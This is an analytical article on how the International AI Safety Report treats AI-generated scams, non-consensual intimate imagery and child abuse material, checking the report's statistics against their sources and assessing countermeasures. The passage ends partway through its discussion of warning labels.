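# The International AI Safety Report on scams, intimate imagery and child abuse material made with AI

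## What is the report, and which harms from fake content does it cover?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images or imitating a voice. Independent researchers write it for governments, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they bring and the methods that reduce those risks. Section 2.1.1, about five pages long in both full editions, covers the use of AI to make fake content to harm people, including cloned voices for telephone scams, fake nude photographs and sexual images of children.

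### Who commissions, writes and reviews it

The project dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union (EU) agreed there to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising the best existing research. They would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

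The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research, so section 2.1.1 can be no better than the studies behind it. The writers were not expected to count deepfake frauds themselves. The report also makes no policy recommendations, because its stated aim is to inform policy and leave the choices to governments. Another reason is probably that nominees from China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the EU all advised on the 2025 text, and they would agree on what a survey found far sooner than on what a legislature should ban. The section closes with a paragraph on challenges for policymakers, which in the 2025 report describes the limits of relying only on technical and reactive measures but doesn't propose a law.

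The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributing experts. They include the writers, most of them from universities and research institutes; a group of senior advisers; and an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Civil-society groups and companies also comment on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 report, and OpenAI joined them in 2026, so some of the reviewers build the systems under review. However, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

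For the second full edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers incorporate the feedback "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. If experts still disagree, the writers can note dissenting views in the text, under the procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

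The panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) has members nominated by 29 countries, one fewer than in the previous edition. The two membership lists show that the missing country is the United States.

### The editions so far

| Edition | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 report | January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
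| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and their implications for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India |

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* by Bengio and 74 other experts (2024), already had a section titled "Harm to individuals through fake content", and the 2025 report kept that section title. Work on the 2025 text stopped on 5 December 2024, so its section on fake content relies on evidence from before that date.

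The Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that one report a year could not keep pace with the field. They issued the first update in October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). About six weeks later, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) focused on safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's notice on that update, *Second key update* (2025), still described it as the second of two when officials revised the notice on 1 June 2026.

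### The terms

The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. In malicious use, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, such as false medical advice from a chatbot. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the wide deployment of AI across society. Section 2.1.1, on fake content, comes under malicious use, alongside sections on the manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

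The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines AI-generated fake content as audio, text or visual content from generative AI that shows people or events falsely "in a malicious or deceptive way". A deepfake is a type of fake content that uses audio or visuals to misrepresent a real person as doing or saying something they didn't. A phishing email that a language model wrote in a bank's name is therefore fake content but not a deepfake, while a clone of the bank manager's voice is both.

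Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or intimate images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means material that depicts the sexual abuse of children, including AI-generated material. These categories overlap with each other and with deepfakes. A fake nude picture of a 14-year-old classmate is a deepfake, NCII and CSAM, while a generated image of a child who does not exist is CSAM but not a deepfake, because it misrepresents no real person. The maker of such an image may not be trying to deceive anyone, and it counts as fake content only because the definition covers "malicious" content as well as "deceptive" content.

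Nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, fit the review's scope less well because each does a single job, while the review is meant to cover AI that does many. The definition of fake content still includes them because it requires only generative AI. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues address the mismatch more directly by noting in their statement of scope that developers often adapt general-purpose models to narrower applications.

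### Four ways to harm a person

A table in the 2025 report, Table 2.1, divides the harms to individuals into four kinds.

The first category is *scams and fraud*. A criminal might clone someone's voice to authorise a payment, or to call a parent and pose as their child in urgent need of money. Bengio mentions cases ranging from bank executives who transferred millions to ordinary people who sent small sums to a supposed relative. Both the person who pays and the person whose voice the criminal copied can be victims.

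In *blackmail and extortion*, the criminal makes a compromising fake, typically an intimate image, and threatens to release it unless the target pays. Some extortionists instead demand business secrets or real nude pictures, which give them something worse to threaten with. The threat can work even if nobody else ever sees the fake.

*Sabotage* means releasing a fake of someone in a compromising situation in order to ruin their reputation, damage their career or push them out of public life. It depends on other people seeing the fake. The 2025 report gives the example of fake pictures of professional athletes taking drugs, which led some of the athletes to lose business deals.

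The remaining row is *psychological abuse and bullying*, where the purpose is to distress the victim. The clearest example is pupils running a classmate's photograph through a nudify app and sharing the result around the school. The International AI Safety Report notes that the victims of this kind of abuse are often children.

The table sorts harms by the perpetrator's purpose, not by the type of content. The same fake nude could be used first for blackmail and then, once the target has refused to pay, for sabotage. Sorting by purpose leaves no separate row for CSAM or for sexual deepfakes that people make or watch for gratification, with no wish to extort, discredit or torment the person shown. The report discusses both in the paragraphs after the table, so the table is best read as a list of motives for targeting somebody, not a list of everything in the section.

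### Where harm to individuals ends and public opinion begins

Section 2.1.2 of the 2025 report, on the manipulation of public opinion, also covers fake content and defines it in exactly the same words as 2.1.1. It deals with influence campaigns and their effects on society, rather than the harm to individuals covered in 2.1.1.

The distinction matters because the two problems depend on different evidence. Researchers disagree about whether cheap, realistic fakes make mass manipulation more effective. Some argue that the main obstacle is reaching enough people, not producing the content. That argument hardly applies to a blackmailer, who only has to reach the victim, or to a pupil who can share a fake in a class group chat. Doubts about the power of AI propaganda are therefore no reason to doubt the harm from extortion or bullying.

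Some fakes harm both individuals and the public. Suppose someone fakes a recording of a candidate taking a bribe. The damage to the candidate is sabotage (the table mentions politics), and the effect on voters belongs in 2.1.2. Under harm to individuals, Bengio also describes a "silencing effect": the fear of becoming a target can drive people out of politics or journalism, even if nobody has attacked them. If this happens often, it harms the public too, though the evidence for this effect is largely anecdotal.

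The 2026 report limits section 2.1.1 to harm from fake content "other than by manipulation", especially harm to individuals, and widens section 2.1.2 to cover influence and manipulation of every kind, from political persuasion to emotional dependence on chatbots. This new boundary is harder to apply, because a voice-clone scam is manipulation on almost any understanding of the word. Such scams appear in both sections, as a row of the table in 2.1.1 and as an example in 2.1.2 of criminals manipulating people into sending money.

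### What changed in the 2026 report

The section is now titled "AI-generated content and criminal activity", which names the conduct rather than the people harmed, as the old title did. The new title suits fraud and blackmail well but the rest of the table less well, since bullying among schoolchildren is not always a crime and defamation is a civil matter in many countries. It also leaves room for harms beyond the individual. Bengio and colleagues mention, for instance, that deepfakes may make court evidence less reliable. They also dropped a sentence from the 2025 report that presented these harms as a threat to universal human rights, including the right to protection from attacks on one's honour and reputation.

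The table in the 2026 edition replaces the label "sabotage" with "defamation", but both words refer to the same thing. The description beside the label is identical in the two editions, and the main text of the 2026 section still uses "sabotage".

The larger change was that the 2026 report narrowed its overall scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which each had a section in 2025. The report names the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as one of the bodies that will assess such broader concerns.

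The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still covers fake content, although the topic is not an obvious fit. The report notes that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical expertise, and a teenager with a nudify app is far from the frontier of AI. The case for keeping the topic is that the images and voices become more convincing as the underlying models improve, and that the report's definition of emerging risks explicitly includes those already doing documented harm. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the launch, lists the rise in deepfake incidents among its six key highlights (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

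The report's overall conclusions barely changed between its two editions. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the harms of general-purpose AI that are "already well established", and judged that no combination of existing techniques could fully resolve them. A year later, they again found that the harms were well documented but that data on their frequency and severity were limited. They added that detection cannot be a complete answer, because some of this material does harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

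## What does the report claim about scams, sexual imagery and child abuse material, and how good are its sources?

Most of the harm statistics in section 2.1.1 concern sexual imagery. Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a number of victims or a total for losses from scams. The few figures on child sexual abuse material come from a training dataset and a single survey question. Most of the report's numbers come from real studies with reasonable methods, but Bengio and colleagues misreport several of them, overstating some and understating others.

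### Scams, identity theft and extortion

Most of the frauds in the 2025 report are old ones that AI makes more convincing, for example by cloning the voice of a relative who is supposedly in trouble. In identity theft, criminals try to fool an institution with the same kind of fake, perhaps to open a bank account in the victim's name or to get login details from a system administrator. Extortion is different because the victim usually knows the picture is fake, and pays for fear that other people will think it's real.

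Bengio relied mainly on sources from 2020 to 2023 for these claims. Two date from 2020: a report by the EU police agency Europol and the security company Trend Micro, and a study of threat scenarios for the financial system by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A 2023 article by P. V. Falade covers ChatGPT and two chatbots for criminals, FraudGPT and WormGPT. An FBI alert from June 2023 comes closest to evidence of harm because it describes victims' reports of explicit fakes, but it gives no count. These sources are good enough to show that the methods exist, but not how often criminals use them.

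The 2025 report cites no source for its sentence about bank executives who transferred millions of dollars. A very similar fraud did happen. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that a finance employee had sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after joining a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The company later turned out to be Arup, which is an engineering firm, not a bank, and the employee was not an executive. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write of "executives" in general and cite two sources. One is a taxonomy of AI misuse by Google researchers. The other, a paper on the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported cases), dates from 2021, before the Arup fraud.

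Some well-known cases are less certain than they look. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, describes a call that the chief executive of a British energy firm took in March 2019. The caller seemed to be the head of the firm's German parent company, with the right accent and manner of speaking, and the chief executive wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and publicized the case to raise awareness, according to Fortune (2019). But a skilled mimic could have made the call, since nobody released a recording and, as Ajder and colleagues point out, there is no proof that the voice was synthetic.

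The 2026 report uses newer sources of much the same kind. One is an FBI alert on AI in financial fraud, issued on 3 December 2024, two days before work on the 2025 report stopped. Another is a 2025 study by Simon Moseley of romance fraud, in which criminals fake a relationship to get money. Bengio and colleagues cite both only to show that cases of serious harm exist, and sources like these can support that modest claim.

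Both editions cite a survey that has a figure on scams, but neither prints it. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults in May and June 2024, and 9% said they had personally come across a deepfake that copied the identity of someone they knew for a scam. Coming across a scam doesn't mean losing money to it, and people misremember. When asked about specific political deepfakes, an average of 9.1% of respondents recalled seeing each real one, but 3.5% also recalled deepfakes that the researchers had invented for the survey. The 9% could also be too low, because someone who fell for a good voice clone may never have found out.

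### Non-consensual intimate imagery

The most prominent statistic in both editions is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. It comes from Deeptrace, which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019. Dedicated deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites hosted 802, leaving 622 of other kinds.

The percentage depends heavily on where the researchers looked. They could count videos fairly directly on sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" returned too many videos that were merely about deepfakes, so they included only channels that mainly published deepfakes. They would have missed a satirical deepfake on an ordinary channel, which raises the pornographic share. The 96% also excludes still images, which are what nudify apps typically make. DeepNude, an early nudify app, launched in June 2019, while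 the count was under way.

The 2025 report dates the figure to 2019. The 2026 report omits the date, and its summary states the claim in the present tense and credits it to "studies", although Deeptrace is the only source. The technology has changed a great deal since 2019. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, people making sexual deepfakes used to depend on face-swapping software that required expertise. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, then made the practice far more common. The pornographic share today could therefore be higher or lower than 96%.

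Bengio misread a second Deeptrace finding, writing in the 2025 report that 81% of "deepfake abuse" on YouTube targets female entertainers and 12% female politicians. The YouTube videos were not pornographic, and 61% of the people in them were men. The 81% and 12% are the shares of all subjects, men and women, who worked in entertainment and politics respectively. Ajder and colleagues did not break the professions down by sex or describe the videos as abuse. The YouTube sample was also small, at under 500 videos, compared with 7,144 from five pornography sites, as Vice reported. The finding that all the subjects on the pornography sites were women does stand. Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had not found a single pornographic deepfake of a man. The 2026 report leaves out the YouTube claim.

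The 2026 report puts the share of UK adults who say they have seen deepfake pornography at 15%, but the figure in its source, a survey by Sippy and colleagues, is 18.8%. The 15% is the survey's average for three kinds of harmful deepfake: pornography, scams (9%) and a residual group that includes health misinformation (15.8%). The 2025 report cited the same survey as evidence that women were more afraid than men of becoming a target of deepfake pornography. The data support that, though men were more likely to have seen it.

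The 2026 report overstates how many people reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. It puts the figure at 2.2% of over 16,000 respondents in ten countries, but that includes anyone who reported that someone had made a deepfake pornographic video of them, had posted or sent one, or had threatened to. Only 1.2% reported that someone had made one. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) gives the lower number when it cites the earlier paper.

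Yet 1.2% is too narrow a measure, because it includes only videos that the victims identified as deepfakes. In a 2025 paper that appears to use the same survey, Umbach and colleagues report that 8.0% of 16,693 adults said someone had digitally altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual. This broader measure would include crude edits made in a photo editor, so the share with AI-made images of any kind was presumably between 1.2% and 8.0% when the survey took place in mid-2023.

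| Experience since the age of 18 | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone made a deepfake pornographic video of them | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Someone posted or sent one | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Someone threatened to post or send one | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Someone digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way | 8.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

Men reported most of these experiences significantly more often than women did. The exception was posting or sending, where the difference could be due to chance. Neither edition mentions this result, which fits poorly with the statement in both that such abuse overwhelmingly targets women and girls.

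Part of the explanation is that the studies count different things. Deeptrace counted public videos, nearly all of actresses and singers, and each of the ten most frequent targets appeared in more than a hundred. A survey counts each person once, and only if they know about the image. Across all the forms of image-based abuse in the survey, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, and they more often named a current partner as the perpetrator. Men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny. It seems that the published material overwhelmingly shows women and that women suffer more from this kind of abuse, but men are probably victims more often than a reader of either edition would guess.

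The main new sources in 2026 study the tools rather than the victims. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular, easy-to-find nudify websites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that users should have the consent of the person pictured. This supports the 2026 report's statement that the vast majority of nudify apps explicitly target women, at least among easy-to-find sites. For ethical reasons the researchers uploaded no photographs, so the study covers what the sites advertise, not what customers do with them. An article about the study for USENIX, a computing association, puts the average price of a picture at $0.64, compared with $87.50 for a custom video on a forum that has since closed. The gap fits the report's claim that the barrier to making this material has fallen,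 though a picture and a video are different products.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) has more striking numbers, but the 2026 report prints none of them and cites the paper only for the point that users can find alternatives to systems with safeguards. The researchers found 34,439 downloadable models on the model-sharing site Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most are small add-ons that adapt an open-weight image generator to one person's likeness, and they can be made from as few as 20 photographs. Some of the people targeted are not widely known, including one who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled 2,083 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% depicted women (the match with Deeptrace's 96% is a coincidence).

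It's hard to say how much of this is for sexual use. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude". But Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so creators have reason to avoid tags that reveal a sexual purpose. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) supports the broad claim about women. It examined requests for sexual deepfakes and online discussion of them, and found that women were disproportionately the targets and that public humiliation was a common motive.

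### Child sexual abuse material

According to both editions, people can use AI to generate CSAM. Both cite a 2023 study, which they describe as finding "hundreds of images" of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train image generators. In that study, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 3,200 suspected items in LAION-5B, a vast list of links to images on the web, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. "Hundreds" therefore slightly understates the number of confirmed images and greatly understates the number of suspected ones.

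The more serious problem is relevance. Thiel searched the training data for existing abuse images. Their presence harms the children in the pictures and may help to explain why a model can produce such material, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used a model to do so. A section about malicious use needs evidence of such use, and neither edition gives a figure for it.

The 2025 report has one other number, from a 2024 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. It correctly states that 17% of adults who had seen a sexual deepfake in the previous six months thought they had seen one of a minor. In the survey, 43% of people aged 16 and over had seen any deepfake, and about one in seven of those had seen a sexual one, so the 17% comes to roughly 1% of everyone in that age group. These viewers had to judge for themselves whether the image was fake and how old the person was. The 2026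 report doesn't use the figure.

The 2025 report relies on a law paper about the definition of intimate images when it discusses pupils who make fake nudes of their classmates. The 2026 report keeps that source and adds two. It cites Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford for the statement that the overall prevalence is unclear. They gathered the views of educators, platforms, police, legislators and victims. The other new source is by Miranda Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 US teachers. Most of the teachers expected the problem to grow, but none knew of a case at their own school. Bengio and colleagues fairly describe this as a small study in which educators expressed concern, but they place it just after the claim that reported incidents are rising, which it can't support.

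The report could have drawn on larger surveys. Hawkins and colleagues, whose paper the 2026 report cites, mention that 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and that 13% of UK teenagers had some experience of a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither number measures the share of teenagers who were victims. Hundreds of pupils at a large school could have heard of the same incident.

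### Did the evidence show an increase?

According to the summary of the 2025 section, new evidence suggested "a significant increase in the prevalence" of deepfakes online. The matching sentence in the main text refers only to "a significant prevalence", and the evidence for it is the Ofcom survey, with figures of 43% for people aged 16 and over and 50% for children aged 8 to 15. A single survey can't show a trend. The word "increase" may be an editing slip, but it is in the summary, the part a busy official is most likely to read.

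An increase is still very likely, and some evidence for one was readily available. Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos nearly doubled in seven months, from 7,964 in December 2018 to 14,678. Sippy and colleagues quote a 2023 count of 95,820 videos by the website Home Security Heroes, reportedly a 550% rise since 2019. That percentage fits a starting point of 14,678. If Deeptrace's count was the baseline, the comparison is between two organisations' counts, and some of the growth could come from a more thorough search. The upload dates in Hawkins and colleagues' data are more consistent because they come from one site and one tag. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. However, that study came out too late for the 2025 report, and it measures the supply of tools, not the number of people harmed.

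The 2026 report is also less up to date on sexual deepfakes than it looks. The three percentages in its summary (96%, 15% and 2.2%) come from studies that the 2025 report already cited, although only the 96% appeared there as a number. The data date from 2019, 2024 and probably 2023. None of the studies collected data in 2025, but a reader who compares the two editions could easily take the longer list of figures as a sign that the abuse spread that year.

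## Why could the report not say how common these harms are, and can anyone say now?

The 2.2% from the ten-country survey is the only figure in either full edition for how many people say they have been victims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data, but they have described it differently each time, in ways that can look contradictory.

### Three verdicts on the evidence

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio described harm to individuals from fake content as "relatively well-documented". The 2025 report called the scientific evidence "limited" and described most accounts of such cases as anecdotal. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that the occurrence of these harms is well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

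All three statements can be true because they answer different questions. In 2024 Bengio was comparing kinds of malicious use. Scams with real victims are well documented compared with biological weapons, where he found no strong evidence that the systems of the time posed a risk. The 2025 verdict was about how often the harms happen, which individual cases can't show. The 2026 wording includes both points and is the clearest of the three.

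The report's standards of evidence also seem to have tightened after the interim edition. In that edition, Bengio wrote that AI-enabled fraud was growing globally. He also cited a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" (attempts to trick people into handing over information or access) in a sample of email accounts in early 2023, and linked it to the spread of ChatGPT. The timing is weak evidence that the attackers used ChatGPT, and the figure is missing from section 2.1.1 in both later editions. By 2025, the report described growth in fake content as something that "many experts believe". So the gloomier verdict of 2025 probably doesn't mean that the evidence had got worse.

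Bengio and colleagues are less careful in the introduction to the 2026 edition, where they list harms from AI-generated media among the risks that "now have robust empirical evidence". That is defensible if it means evidence that the harms exist, but an official who reads only the introduction could easily think somebody has measured how common they are.

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted crimes would not show how much AI adds to the overall risk, since some of them would have happened without AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the limited data make this addition hard to assess.

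### Why cases go unreported

All three editions attribute the lack of data partly to victims' reluctance to report. A bank that admits to falling for a deepfake may lose customers' trust. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself has to show it to strangers, and may fear that the complaint will draw more attention to it.

Both full editions cite the 2020 report by Europol and Trend Micro for this point, but the claim differs between them. The 2025 edition says people targeted with compromising fakes stay silent out of embarrassment and fear of further harm, while the 2026 edition gives the same two motives for why institutions and individuals don't report fraud. A source from 2020 can't have measured how victims of today's voice clones or nudify apps behave, so the claim is best treated as a plausible explanation, not a finding.

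The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly tally from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives some independent support for this. It says that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from reporting it or asking for help. It also says that some victims of ransomware, where criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, report the attack but no loss, which makes the loss total artificially low. These are impressions, though they come from investigators who see many cases.

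Other victims don't report AI because they never notice it. In the interim report, Bengio mentioned that AI can be difficult to detect in a fraud, but the later passages on gaps in the evidence mention only reluctance to report. A confidential hotline may help someone who is ashamed, but it won't help a grandfather who still believes he spoke to his grandson. The 2026 report calls for several ways in which incidents can be "detected or reported", which could cover both problems.

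The full editions also list particular gaps. In 2025 these were financial fraud with deepfakes, extortion and sabotage. The 2026 list drops financial fraud and adds CSAM in schools. The 2026 section has no new figure for fraud, though, and still uses it as its example of underreporting. CSAM in schools probably joined the list because of the study by Grossman and colleagues.

### What the incident databases count

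Without systematic measurements, Bengio and colleagues rely mostly on collections of individual cases. They name the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on incident reporting in aviation, which has helped to make flying safer. Its cases come mainly from news and trade media, and members of the public can submit reports for editors to review, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The editors must also work out whether a new report concerns a case already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes to speed this up with software that retrieves similar incidents.

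A record in the database can therefore be based on many articles. It may also involve no injury or loss, because the editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. They say the OECD monitor indexes similar public reports with different methods and tools. The "hazards" in the monitor's name are events that could lead to harm but haven't yet.

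The 2026 report charts the monthly number of events that the OECD monitor files under "content generation". That number has risen significantly since 2021. This is good evidence that the public record of such cases is growing, and Bengio and colleagues carefully call them "reported" incidents. But the category describes what the AI did, not who was harmed, so a fake video of a politician could be counted together with the blackmail of a teenager.

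The chart also can't show how fast the harm itself is growing. The number of recorded cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the share that somebody records, and a database reveals only the product. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 if the press pays more attention | Year 2 if the press loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
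| Share of cases recorded | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cases recorded | 100 | 200 | 75 |

In the middle column, recorded cases double although no more people are harmed. A similar effect may well explain part of the actual rise in recorded cases since 2021, because ChatGPT made AI a major news topic from late 2022. In the last column, harm grows by half but recorded cases fall. The same could happen in the coming years if voice-clone scams become too ordinary to be news.

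The share also differs between kinds of case. McGregor noted in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. A $25 million deepfake fraud makes news around the world, but a pensioner's loss of $500 to a cloned voice may not even make the local paper. McGregor presented the database as a way to stop failures from recurring, and a lopsided sample is much less of a problem for that purpose.

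Deciding what counts as one incident is hard even when the reports are good. Suppose a boy runs photographs of 30 classmates through a nudify app. An editor could enter one incident or 30. Paeth and colleagues describe this problem, and add that journalists often merge cases into a larger story before editors see them. If the pictures circulate for a year, it's also unclear which month the incident should be counted in.

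Severity is even harder to measure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a scheme for classifying the harm in the AI Incident Database, which separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Annotators had applied it to only 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. Much of the damage from a fake nude is presumably intangible, and the team concedes that it is inherently difficult to know whether intangible harm definitely occurred.

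Bengio and colleagues cite this paper to support their statement that underreporting and unreliable statistics make the scale of the problem hard to assess. It supports the claim about unreliable statistics much better than the one about underreporting, because it is mainly about what editors do with the reports they receive. It also gives reason to doubt that a legal duty to report would settle the matter. Companies may not have kept the relevant records, and nobody can observe whether a fraud would have succeeded without AI.

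### What the FBI's new count adds

Bengio and colleagues had issued no further Key Update by June 2026, so their February assessment of how common these harms are was still their latest. The most useful new number is the FBI's 2025 total for complaints involving AI, which it had not published separately before. The 2026 report could not have used this total because its evidence stops before December 2025.

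The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, or 2.2% of the million or so its complaint centre received in 2025. Reported losses from these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The FBI applies the label only if the complainant mentions AI, and it believes many victims don't realise AI played a part, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The count also misses everyone who never complains, which is why AARP, an organisation for older Americans, thinks the bureau's fraud totals are probably only a fraction of the true toll.

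Other errors inflate the count. A victim may blame a voice clone for the work of a skilled mimic, as may have happened at the British energy firm. Someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI in a complaint, whether or not the criminals used any. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted, which is too strong a word for this kind of label. The FBI's figure is still more likely to be too low than too high.

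The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. The mix of crimes could explain the difference, even if AI doesn't make fraud more lucrative. Investment scams made up 71% of AI-related losses, against 41% of losses overall, and the average investment complaint was about $118,500 with or without AI. Age explains little of the difference, since people aged 60 and over accounted for 39% of AI-related losses ($352 million, according to AARP) and 37% of all reported losses.

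If the 2026 figure is higher, the invented example will apply to it too, because publicity about AI scams leads more victims to mention AI when they complain.

Dollar losses are also a poor measure of the harm from extortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. People under 20 sent 11,316 of them and reported average losses of about $115, compared with about $2,400 for people aged 60 and over. This doesn't mean that the teenagers suffered less. Criminals often demand more pictures instead of money, which adds nothing to the losses. The 75,000 submissions also aren't a count of deepfakes, because in the pattern that the FBI describes as more common, someone posing as a friend or romantic interest tricks the victim and obtains real images.

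### Counting the abuse of children

The FBI referred more than 5,700 of the sextortion submissions, all involving minors, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This US non-profit runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, most of them from technology companies. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, look for abuse material online and assess it. Both organisations count reports or material, which can't easily be converted into a number of children. One offender can generate thousands of images of a single child, or of no real child. Images that people make and keep on their own computers may never reach either organisation.

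A CyberTipline report that involves generative AI may concern a newly generated image, an old photograph that a user uploaded to an AI service, or one that a company found while checking its training data. A company that scans a huge dataset could therefore file many reports without anyone having generated an image. Nobody can tell whether a jump in these reports reflects a jump in AI-made abuse material without knowing how many came from training data. Thiel's search of a training dataset likewise doesn't measure how much abuse material was made with AI.

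Surveys of children come closer to a count of victims, since a child may tick a box about something they never told a teacher or the police. But they have the same blind spots as the surveys of adults, and questions about what pupils have heard at school don't measure how many are victims. Asking respondents every year whether someone had made such an image of them, and whether they had told anyone, would measure both the harm and the share of it that gets reported.

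## Which countermeasures does the report assess, and how well do they work?

There are no reliable counts of victims, so nobody can check whether a countermeasure reduces their number. Bengio and colleagues therefore judge most measures by narrower tests, such as how often people or software spot a fake. The 2025 report's section on fake content dealt almost entirely with recognising it, and the 2026 version adds ways to stop people from making it.

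| Measure | Verdict in the 2025 section | Verdict in the 2026 section |
|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | Limited effectiveness | Only a modest impact |
| Detection software | Sometimes helps, but fundamental challenges remain | Limited effectiveness |
| Watermarks | Promising, but moderately skilled actors can usually remove them | Promising, but skilled actors can remove a watermark used alone |
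| Origin records in genuine media | Not discussed | A complement to watermarks |
| Logs of AI outputs | Not discussed | Promising, but hard to scale, open to evasion and bad for privacy |
| Access limits and content filters | Left to a later chapter | Useful, but users of open-weight models can bypass them |
| Removing sexual content from training data | Not discussed | "Emerging as an effective method" |

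### Warning labels

According to both editions, warning labels raised the share of people who correctly identified a deepfake from 10.7% to 21.6%. Both cite a 2022 version of an experiment that Lewis, Vu and colleagues later published as *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023).

The researchers recruited 1,093 people in the UK and showed them a short interview with the actor Tom Cruise, followed by five more clips of him. One group saw five genuine clips. The other two saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. The researchers warned only one of these two groups that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake.

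When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, viewers who had no warning were no more likely to say yes if they had seen the deepfake (32.9%) than if they had seen only genuine clips (34.1%). The warned group had to pick out the fakes, and 21.6% chose only the deepfake. Another 45% chose more than one clip, so they mistook at least one genuine video for a fake.

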